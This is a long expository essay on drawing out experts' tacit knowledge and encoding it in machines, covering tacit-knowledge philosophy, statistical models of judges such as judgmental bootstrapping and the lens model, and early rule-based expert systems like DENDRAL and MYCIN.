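# Eliciting tacit expert judgment and encoding it in AI systems that outlive the expert

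## What experts know but cannot say

Tacit knowledge is what a person can use in practice but cannot fully put into words. Experienced professionals rely on it heavily, and it tends to be lost when they retire. For about a century, people have tried to keep some of it by building it into machines, which takes two steps, elicitation and encoding. Elicitation is any procedure for drawing out what an expert knows, by questions, observation or analysis of past decisions. Encoding puts the result into a form a machine can run, such as a formula, a set of rules, the trained weights of a neural network or a text file.

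The psychologist Gary Klein had trouble eliciting expert judgment in the 1980s, when he interviewed firefighters for a US Army-funded study of how people make life-and-death decisions under time pressure. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls that the first firefighter he interviewed, who had 16 years in the service, could not think of any decision he had ever made and said he just followed the procedures. When Klein asked to see the manual, the man told him, "It's not written down. You just know."

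Klein stopped asking about decisions and asked about particular cases instead. One fire commander, who also insisted that he never decided anything, described a call from the week before to a single-family house with smoke at the back, probably from a kitchen fire. He had sent his crew in through the house with a hose, and they had put it out. Klein said that he, as an outsider, would have gone round the back, broken a window and sprayed from there, so that nobody had to be inside a burning building. The commander replied that this was a bad idea, because water from outside pushes the fire further into the house, whereas a crew inside drives it out. He said he would attack from outside if another house stood close enough to catch fire.

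That reply contains a rule, the reason for it and a condition for breaking it, and it took a naive question to get them. Suppose an engineer had skipped the question and built a program only from the commander's past fires. The program would send the crew inside for kitchen fires in detached houses, as he did. It would have outcome agreement with him, meaning it gives the same answers as the expert on the cases compared. But it might lack process fidelity, which means reaching those answers for the same reasons and from the same cues (pieces of information about a case that a judge may use, such as smoke at the back). If none of the past fires had a neighbouring house a few feet away, the difference would show at the first fire that did.

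The commander was telling the truth, if deciding means comparing options. Klein, in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, reports that commanders recognised a typical situation and the action that went with it in over 80% of the cases his team collected. Fewer than 12% of the cases showed any sign of comparing options. Other experts also struggle to explain their judgments. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses who spotted infections in newborns before blood tests detected them and could not at first describe how.

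### Knowing how and knowing that

The standard terms for this gap, "knowing that" and "knowing how", come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Knowing that is knowledge of facts, such as that Turin is in Italy. Knowing how is the kind of knowledge people have when they can swim or play the piano. Ryle argued against the view, which he called the intellectualist legend, that knowing how consists of knowing facts.

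Ryle's best-known argument is a regress, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions of it. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the person first consults some relevant truth. People can consult truths well or badly, since they may pick a maxim that does not fit the situation. So the consulting needs an earlier act of consulting to guide it, that one needs another, and nobody could ever begin. In a second version, Ryle described a student who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts that too and still does not see it. More truths will not help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference. Anyone who writes down an expert's rules faces the same problem, since somebody or something must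 still apply them well.

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi was more interested in why experts cannot say what they know. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and he explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist has focal awareness of riding and subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular adjustments it relies on. Polanyi held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once, so a cyclist who concentrates on the adjustments wobbles. He thought recognition works the same way. A doctor relies on small signs to see a disease, and a witness relies on features to recognise a face. British police at the time kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over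 photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

Polanyi accepted that somebody can study a skill and find out how it works. Elsewhere he stated the rule that cyclists follow, which is to correct a lean by steering towards it on a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean, or *r* ∝ *v*²/*α*. He argued that people could ride bicycles before anybody knew this rule, and that reading it does not teach a child to ride. The pupil still has to discover what the teacher could not tell. Polanyi's claim is therefore about what the expert can report. It leaves open what an observer might work out from video or a stack of old decisions, and a machine might be able to do much more with the formula than a child can.

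### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins came to think that "tacit knowledge" lumps together things that go unsaid for different reasons. His evidence began with a study of the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than its predecessors. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, and in the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he interviewed had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one, and they often failed after a first visit and had to go back.

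Secrecy explains part of this. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But even the laboratories that had working lasers did not fully understand them. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to a template, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In one machine, the inductance of a transformer turned out to be critical, although people then considered it insignificant. A man at the Canadian laboratory spotted this only because of his earlier experience. An interviewer who had asked these experts for the essentials would have been told about precise machining, which was unnecessary, and not about the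 inductance.

In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gives a more everyday example. Someone building a laser from a circuit diagram naturally stands the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode is then too long, so its inductance is too high and the laser fails. Someone who has seen a working laser builds a metal frame to hold the capacitor close enough to keep the lead short. The diagram is correct but doesn't show how long the lead should be.

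Collins's study was small, covering seven laboratories and one device, and he conceded that someone might be able to build the laser from published information alone. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but when an American group decided to follow it, they first telephoned its authors. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that no laboratory succeeded when its informant was a middleman who had not built the laser himself, a finding that bears directly on anyone who interviews experts for a living.

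Much of what the laser builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge, a term Collins uses in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Such knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unsaid because somebody is keeping it secret or does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. For a machine to acquire it, somebody must notice the gap, get the missing piece from a person who has it while that person is available, and write it down.

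Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that science can in principle spell this out too. A machine could acquire it if someone worked out the mechanism, as in Polanyi's formula, and supplied suitable sensors and motors, or if the machine found its own method through practice. It would not need to balance the way a human body does.

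Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals have it by taking part. Chicago Reference, summarising Collins's 2010 book, contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding one in traffic, where the rider must understand what other people on the road expect. Collins's own example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baking, but the people who share the standard must judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Collins sees no way to describe this kind of knowledge fully "as far as we can foresee". A machine would have to become socialised, which means joining in the group's life and keeping up as its standards change.

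Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, blames the failures of 1980s expert systems, which applied rules taken from interviews with specialists, on their lack of socialisation. Their builders described a group's practices from outside, and the rules could not cover the occasions when a competent member would break them. He grants that neural networks come closer to socialisation, because they learn from the language people use and can follow it as it changes.

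Researchers disagree about how much of experts' tacit knowledge language models can acquire. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They declined to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations ran in a closed circle, and the argument belonged to a tired genre of attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that scientists acquire this sort of judgment mainly in conversation within closed groups of experts, which language models do not reach. This is partly a problem of access, which could change if people record the conversations. Most of the physicists' reasons also came out once Collins asked, which makes them look like what he calls relational tacit knowledge, the kind that people could state but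 haven't. But nobody could state how much mutual citation is too much. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, but she uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which concerns the causal structure behind behaviour, so she and Collins could both be right.

Collins also stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. A retiring expert therefore cannot help much in identifying which parts of the job they could explain if asked a good question.

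### A one-minute lesson in chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Professional sexers glance at the bead, a pinhead-sized bump inside the bird's vent. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, and they are famous for being unable to explain how. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one sexer as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

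The psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They watched him work, then gave him photographs of chicks' vents and asked him to circle the part that mattered. By comparing the circled areas, they worked out that the male bead bulged outwards while the female bead was flat or hollow. They sketched this contrast, and Carlson agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

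Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tested the description in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*. They asked 36 students and academics with no experience to judge the sex of chicks in 18 photographs, nine of each sex. Half then spent about a minute with a sheet explaining where to find the bead and what shapes to look for, and everyone judged the photographs again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among those given the sheet and fell from 59% to 54% among the rest. Five professionals with an average of 24 years of full-time work scored 72% on the same photographs.

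The novices had not become better than the professionals at the job. The photographs came from an article meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and weighting the results by how often each type occurs raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. Professionals are also used to live birds, whose beads they can press to see how the shape changes. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could have matched the professionals in a hatchery, where so much depends on manual skill.

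After the lesson, novices had trouble with much the same pictures as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups across pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. Two random halves of the professional group correlated at only 0.57, although with five people that benchmark is unreliable. Two groups that find the same pictures hard are probably using the same cue, so this is some evidence that the novices were judging the way the professionals do, as well as reaching the same answers. The evidence is incomplete. The professionals said that they also matched birds to "types", and they had spent years learning the rare ones, but the sheet covered none of this.

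Horsey goes further and argues that skills which feel like seeing a whole at a glance all rest on separate cues that experts cannot observe themselves using. In the reading experiments he cites, people asked whether a word names a flower sometimes accept "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must be turning letters into sounds even though reading feels like recognising whole words. It is therefore sensible to look for cues even when an expert reports none, though some skills may have none as simple as a bulge.

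### Is know-how knowledge of facts after all?

Ryle's view was standard among philosophers for decades. Stanley and Williamson challenged it in *Knowing How* (2001) by attacking his regress argument. The argument needs two premises: that performing an action uses knowing how, and that using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating that fact. They replied that the first premise holds only for intentional actions. Someone who trips by accident isn't using knowledge of how to tumble, though a clown who tumbles on purpose is. Contemplating a fact need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light does not set out to consider the proposition that the light is red. So contemplation need not require further know-how, and the regress stops.

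Stanley and Williamson propose that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. The natural objection is that a swimming instructor can point to a swimmer and tell someone at the poolside that this is a way they could swim too. That person then knows the relevant fact but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that a swimmer knows the same fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find that phrase obscure, and some suspect that it brings back Ryle's knowing how under another name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more definite by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that a particular system can already execute. On her account, knowing a task practically means representing it in steps that one can already carry out.

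If Stanley and Williamson are right, every skill rests on a fact that can be found, and an expert's inability to state it is a reason to look for a better method. If Ryle is right, no set of true sentences is enough, and the learner also needs practice. The two views differ less for elicitation than they seem to, because the intellectualist's fact may be one that a person can convey only by demonstrating it ("*this* is the way"). Pavese's version of intellectualism also suggests that the chick-sexing sheet worked so quickly because its readers could already tell a bulge from a hollow. The instructions for the laser's electrodes, by contrast, called for precise machining that one laboratory could not do and did not need.

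### Performing, agreeing and reasoning

People who try to copy an expert do not always decide what would count as success. They may want a system that performs as well as the expert, which they can measure only by checking judgments against the facts, as a hatchery can by cutting open a chick whose sex is in doubt. They may want a system that agrees with the expert, in which case it should reproduce the expert's mistakes too. Or they may want one that reasons as the expert does.

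Chess computers outperformed human experts without reasoning like them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, and he predicted that no computer would ever beat one. Collins recounts that computers won by calculating a little further ahead and estimating the strength of the resulting positions. This difference in reasoning doesn't matter for winning games, because anyone can see the result of each game. It is harder to accept when results arrive late or never. Agreement with the expert can substitute for results only on cases the expert decided. When a new kind of case comes up after the expert has gone, much of the reason to trust the AI system's answer has to come from how the system reached it.

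One of the 18 photographs illustrates how the three aims differ. The chick was female, but all five professionals called it male because the camera angle made a hollow bead look like a bulging one. A copy built to perform well should answer "female", while one built to agree with the professionals should answer "male". A copy that reasons as they do would also answer "male" from the photograph, but given the live chick it would press the bead, watch the shape change and quite possibly answer "female".

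## Statistical models of a judge, 1923 to 1979

Early in the twentieth century, American corn experts rated ears of seed corn by eye to predict how large a crop they would produce. In *What Is in the Corn Judge's Mind?* (1923), Henry A. Wallace, a farm journalist who later became US vice-president, tried to work out what the experts based their ratings on. He used a formula that predicted an expert's rating of an ear from its measurements.

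Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, credits the ratings and the formula to a 1917 study by Hughes. Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. They largely agreed with one another, and a formula for a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the formula's scores correlated only weakly with the actual yield, and its weights suggested that this was partly because the experts cared too much about ear length.

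Hughes did not report how well the experts' own ratings predicted yield, so the experts may have done somewhat better than the formula, but they had little useful evidence to judge from. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, checked length, weight, number of rows of kernels and several other visible features, and found that only the ear's circumference had any significant relation to yield. They concluded that a judge at a corn show could not pick out the high-yielding ears by looking. The judges' ratings were close to each other and to the formula's, but all of them predicted yield poorly.

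### Capturing a judge's policy

Researchers in several fields took up this method in the 1960s, mostly without knowing of each other's work. Psychologists call it policy capturing, where the "policy" is the set of weights a judge appears to give the cues.

An analyst begins by listing the cues that the judge might be using. Asking the judge helps, but Armstrong advises asking other experts too and adding cues that people may use without realising it, such as a job candidate's height or accent. The analyst expresses each cue as a number and gives the judge a batch of cases to score. Armstrong suggests more than 100 real cases, or at least 20 invented ones. Fewer will do if they are invented because the analyst can stop the cues from rising and falling together, which makes their separate effects easier to see. Linear regression then finds the weights that bring this formula closest to the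 judge's scores:

*J*′ = *a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + *b*₂*X*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*X*ₖ

Here *X*₁ to *X*ₖ are the cues, *b*₁ to *b*ₖ are their weights, *a* is a constant and *J*′ is the predicted judgment. "Closest" means having the smallest sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual judgments. A careful analyst also checks the formula on held-out cases, which the judge has scored but which were not used to fit it.

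An ordinary forecasting formula for corn would have weights fitted to yields, but this one's are fitted to the judge's ratings. The method therefore works even when nobody knows the right answers, but the formula reproduces the judge's mistakes. If outcomes become available later, comparing them with the formula can reveal those mistakes. In a study Armstrong describes, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with the actual assaults (−0.03).

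Some researchers let the formula replace the judge on new cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes named this bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. People now usually call it "judgmental bootstrapping" because "bootstrapping" means something else in statistics. These researchers claimed that the formula could be more accurate than the person it copied, even though it was derived only from that person's judgments.

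### How a copy can beat the original

The explanation uses a picture from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared cues to a lens. A doctor cannot see a disease directly and must judge it through symptoms and test results, which are related to the disease on one side and to the doctor's judgment on the other. In 1964 Kenneth Hammond and colleagues turned this picture into an equation, which Ledyard Tucker then put into its usual form. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used it to work out when a model beats its judge:

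*r* = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All the letters stand for correlations:

- *r* is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- *R*ₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth (*e* is for environment).
- *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge (*s* is for subject).
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums. It is high if the judge's weights order the cases much as the best weights would.
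- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave over. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the judge's own formula in the same cases, and in the same direction, as the truth departs from the best formula.

The model of the judge applies its formula exactly every time, so its *R*ₛ is 1, it has no residual, and its accuracy is *G*·*R*ₑ.

Suppose that *R*ₑ is 0.8, *R*ₛ is 0.7 and *G* is 0.9. The judge knows roughly how much each cue matters but applies that knowledge unevenly. If *C* is 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The difference of 0.22 comes from the judge's departures from a formula derived from the judge's own answers.

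Some of those departures may reflect real insight. Perhaps the judge notices that two symptoms together mean something that neither means alone, which a weighted sum misses. That would raise *C*. In this example, the two square roots are 0.6 and about 0.71, with a product of about 0.43. The judge's accuracy is then 0.504 + 0.43*C*, which exceeds the model's 0.72 only if *C* is greater than about 0.50. A judge whose insight gives a *C* of 0.2 would score 0.59, still below the model.

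A judge whose *R*ₛ is low may have tacit knowledge that the formula misses, or may just be tired. Goldberg wrote that a clinician "has his days", and he listed boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among the reasons people judge the same case differently on different occasions. *C* will be high if the judge's departures from the formula are useful knowledge, and near zero if they are noise. Calculating *C* requires the true outcomes, however, so an analyst who turns to bootstrapping because nobody has recorded any cannot tell which kind of judge they are copying.

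### Twenty-nine clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea on data that did include outcomes. The psychologist Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists, of varying experience, to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's 11 scores on a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The task seemed hard for a weighted sum, because clinicians believed that telling the two groups apart required looking at the pattern of scores, not adding up single ones.

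Goldberg fitted a formula to each of 29 clinicians' ratings, and 25 of the formulas were more accurate than the clinician they came from. The formulas usually stayed more accurate on patients they had not been fitted to. Formulas fitted to half of the patients and tested on the other half were more accurate than the clinician in 86% of comparisons, and formulas fitted to only 86 patients and tested on the other 775 were more accurate in 72%.

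The average *C* was 0.08. With Goldberg's averages for the other terms (0.68 for *G*, 0.46 for *R*ₑ and 0.77 for *R*ₛ), a clinician would have needed a *C* of about 0.13 to match their model. So the clinicians knew a little that was not in their models, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency. In one of the seven clinical samples, though, the average *C* was 0.19, and the typical clinician beat the typical model by 0.20 to 0.13.

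The gains were small, and accuracy stayed low. Across all the patients, the average clinician's accuracy was 0.28 and the average model's was 0.31. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised accuracy to 0.35, probably because their individual lapses cancelled out, and a model of this average was slightly less accurate. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses would have reached 0.46. Bootstrapping suits cases where there are no outcomes to fit and no panel of experts to average.

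Later researchers pooled the many studies that used the lens equation. The journal version of *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) draws on 249 task environments (sets of cases and cues) from about five decades. In the 2007 version, Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges were fairly accurate on average, about equally so in the laboratory and in the field, and that the most helpful feedback was information about the task itself. Their averages may need some adjustment because, according to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other artefacts of study design, which could distort their conclusions about when judges do well.

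### Random weights and equal weights

Dawes found the same effect in university admissions. In a study published in 1971, he compared the admissions committee's original ratings of students in the University of Oregon's graduate psychology programme with the faculty's ratings of them after two to five years there. The correlation was only 0.19. A model of the committee, which used test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the student's previous university, had a correlation of 0.25 with the faculty's ratings. The comparison was a little unfair to the committee because it covered only admitted students, and the committee had already rejected the applicants it thought worst.

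Dawes explained at the time that a model extracts the judge's sound principles and leaves out the effects of headaches and boredom. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he quoted this explanation and added, "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether the judge's weights mattered at all. He asked a research assistant to write a program that drew the weights at random but kept their direction, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. They built 10,000 random formulas for each set of data. They also tried putting the cues on a common scale and weighting them equally.

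The other data came from Goldberg's clinicians, students who used ten cues to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois, and a laboratory task in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The table shows the average correlation with the truth.

| Task and judges | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
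|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, 80 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses, laboratory subjects | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

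Equal weights beat the models of the judges in every row. Random weights beat them in three of the five, so the judges' own weights improved on random ones only for the clinicians and the ellipses. In two of the tasks, equal weights also beat weights fitted to the outcomes. Dawes attributed this to having too few cases to estimate that many weights reliably. He and Bernard Corrigan published this reanalysis in 1974, and it became one of the best-known results in the study of judgment.

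When every cue counts in the right direction, only a large error in the weights makes the scores much worse. Dawes imagined four unrelated cues, where the first and third should count twice as much as the second and fourth, and an analyst who instead counts the second and fourth twice as much. The analyst's scores still correlate at 0.80 with the correct ones. Real cues often overlap, as good grades and good test scores do. If every pair of these four cues correlated at 0.5 (after flipping any that count against a case), the correlation between the two sets of scores would rise to 0.96.

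In these studies, the formulas mostly needed an expert to list the cues and the direction in which each one counts. An interviewer could get that in an afternoon. Dawes's 1979 paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, describes how equal weights were applied to a real dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. Seven years earlier, in 1972, Dawes still had some hope that a model might "distill the essence" of a judge's expertise.

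### The same answers from different thinking

The psychologist Paul Hoffman had warned against reading too much into such models before most of this research took place. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) took its key word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemist who determined only their composition would describe them identically, but optical tests reveal that their crystals have different structures. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite when it has formed from aragonite. Hoffman held that a formula for a judge is "paramorphic" in a similar sense, because it can give the right answers at one level of description and leave the underlying process unknown.

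He showed this with two formulas for combining the cues *X* and *Y*, *X* + *Y* and √(*X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*). The formulas describe different calculations but always give the same number when the cues are positive, so no collection of judgments could show which one a judge was using.

Regression weights can also mislead. Hoffman considered a cue that is uncorrelated with the judgments but has a correlation of 0.707 with another cue that does matter. Regression gives the irrelevant cue a weight of −0.566, and would do so even if the judge had never seen it. He proposed a different measure of importance, which gives that cue a value of zero. But his measure corrects only one way of misreading the formula, and it does not show that the judge actually adds up cues.

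Hoffman also asked judges how they thought they decided. Two people rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine cues, then divided 100 points among the cues to show how much each had counted. A formula's predictions correlated 0.948 with the first judge's ratings, which was higher than the correlation between that judge's own ratings on two occasions (0.876). Yet the points this judge assigned differed noticeably from the formula's weights. The second judge's ratings were harder to predict, but that judge's points matched the formula's weights well. A formula can therefore predict someone's ratings closely without matching their account of how they made them, and either the account or the formula could be wrong.

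A counselling psychologist whom Hoffman calls Psychologist D described at length how he judged sociability by looking for patterns in personality scores. He said, for instance, that two of the scales affected his rating only if both were extreme. Hoffman built a formula that followed this description, and it predicted D's judgments slightly less well than a plain weighted sum (0.88 against 0.91). Hoffman suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, although he admitted he was arguing from a sample of one.

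The clinicians who said they looked at patterns may have been right. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed the MMPI ratings that Meehl had collected, using formulas that included how widely the scores in a profile were scattered. These formulas fitted the clinicians' judgments better than the weighted sum did. The weighted sum, which had been the best-known model of those judgments for 25 years, predicted them well but seems to have described them incompletely.

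Dawes's finding about equal weights strengthens Hoffman's case. If very different weights produce nearly the same scores, then a good match with a judge's answers is weak evidence of how much the judge relied on each cue, and almost no evidence of how the judge combined them. Dawes compared formulas with the truth, but the point also holds when they are compared with a judge's answers. Armstrong describes a model of the sentences that 38 New Zealand judges gave to sex offenders, which was about as accurate as a formula that gave every feature of the case equal weight. That formula's accuracy doesn't show that the judges thought every feature equally important.

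### When accuracy is enough, and the broken leg

Hoffman did not consider this a defect. He thought that a scientific model need not resemble the judge's mental process, so long as it predicts well and leads to further tests. A university choosing students or a bank choosing borrowers wants good predictions and has no use for a theory of the expert's mind. Armstrong found 11 comparisons between experts and their models, in which the models did better in eight, worse in one and equally well in two. A formula is also cheap, and Goldberg pointed out that it frees the expert for other work.

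The standard counterexample comes from Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, although the book as a whole argued for formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

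Policy capturing is especially likely to miss such a fact. If a decisive cue appears in one of every 1,000 cases, an analyst who collects 100 judgments to fit the formula and another 200 to test it has a 74% chance of seeing no case with that cue. The formula could then predict the test judgments very well, and the expert would have had no occasion to show that the cue mattered. A fire commander's records could likewise contain no kitchen fires with another house close by.

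Studies in which formulas outperform judges don't settle the matter either. Dawes noted that they compare a judge and a formula on the same coded information, and leave out anything that a clinician might notice but nobody can easily code. Goldberg's clinicians worked from 11 scores without seeing the patient, so they had no chance to notice an exceptional fact such as a broken leg.

There is a good defence of formulas against this objection. In several of the roughly 20 comparisons that Meehl reviewed, the clinicians had extra information and still did no better than the formula. People who may overrule a formula for exceptions like the broken leg are liable to see too many of them. And if real exceptions occur once in 1,000 cases, missing them all hardly changes the average accuracy. Missing them is reasonable to accept in admissions or corn judging, but harder to accept at a suicide prevention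 centre, one of Goldberg's own examples, where a caller might score as low-risk on every coded cue and then mention something that an experienced psychologist would never ignore.

An analyst who thinks of broken legs can add them to the formula as another cue with a large negative weight, but influenza and blizzards would each need their own entry. A person who knows that a broken leg matters because the professor has to get to the cinema can deal with all of these without having met them before. In this field, that kind of reason is called a rationale, and a list of weights does not contain one.

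A broken leg is also an easy case, because anyone can see that it matters. In a specialised field, the decisive fact may look trivial to everyone but the expert, as the transformer's inductance did to most of the laser builders. Once the expert has gone, there may be nobody who knows to overrule the formula.

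## Writing an expert's knowledge as rules, 1965 to 1979

Unlike a weighted formula, an if-then rule can include a condition such as "unless another house stands close by". In 1965 a group at Stanford University began a series of programs, later known as expert systems, that came to store specialists' knowledge mostly as if-then rules.

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started DENDRAL, the first of these systems, to study how scientists form hypotheses. It helped chemists work out the structure of an organic molecule using data from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and records the masses of the pieces. DENDRAL used patterns in the data to identify groups of atoms that were probably present, and generated the structures that contained them. It then predicted each structure's spectrum and ranked the structures by how well the predictions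 matched the real data. Chemists supplied the rules about which bonds break in which arrangements of atoms.

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) concluded that a program like DENDRAL gets its power mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. For one amine (a nitrogen compound), the rules about mass spectra alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the group added some simple rules for interpreting data from a second instrument, only the correct structure remained. Working from instrument data, DENDRAL rivalled human experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had supplied detailed knowledge.

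### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating serious infections, grew out of DENDRAL in the early 1970s. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, developed it with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they first planned a program that would warn doctors about unsuitable antibiotic prescriptions, but soon realised that it would need expert knowledge of how to choose antibiotics. Choosing them takes judgment because doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism.

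MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Rule 009 is a short example, printed in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977): if an organism is Gram-negative (it does not keep the colour of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 (Shortliffe 1976, *Details of the Consultation System*). It gives the strength of belief in the conclusion if all the conditions definitely hold. If some conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *x* and *y*, the combined certainty is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.8.

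The physicians chose these numbers by judgment, and the exact values mattered little. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that two of the researchers, Clancey and Cooper, varied the certainty factors widely and found that MYCIN's decisions on a set of meningitis cases hardly changed. They concluded that the content and structure of the rules mattered more. Dawes had similarly found that using the right cues in a formula matters more than using exact weights.

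### Following a consultation

MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, starting from a question and working back to the facts that would answer it. The program looked for rules whose conclusions bore on the question and checked their conditions. If it had not yet established a condition, it treated that condition as a new question and worked on it in the same way. When it needed a fact that it had no rules for, it asked the user.

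Scott and colleagues show part of a consultation in which MYCIN's goal was to identify an organism from a patient's blood. Rule 009 depends on the organism's Gram stain. MYCIN had no rules to infer the stain, so it prompted the doctor for the result, and the doctor answered that the organism was Gram-negative. But Rule 009 did not apply because the organism was rod-shaped.

Rule 003 identifies an organism by comparing it with other members of its category, so MYCIN's next goal was to find the category. It could do this with Rule 037, under which a Gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. MYCIN had already established all but the last condition, so it asked the doctor whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

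The doctor could type WHY instead of answering a question. MYCIN then displayed Rule 037, with the conditions it had already established and the one it was asking about. Typing WHY again displayed Rule 003, which needed the category. The doctor could also type HOW to see how MYCIN had reached an earlier conclusion. It had used Rule 027 to conclude, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism could grow with or without oxygen. For the Gram stain, MYCIN printed "You said so," because the doctor had entered the result.

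Suppose the doctor then answered that the infection began outside hospital. The weakest condition of Rule 037 has a certainty of 0.8 and the rule's own factor is 0.8, so the certainty that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae is 0.64. MYCIN could now return to Rule 003 and compare the organism with members of that family.

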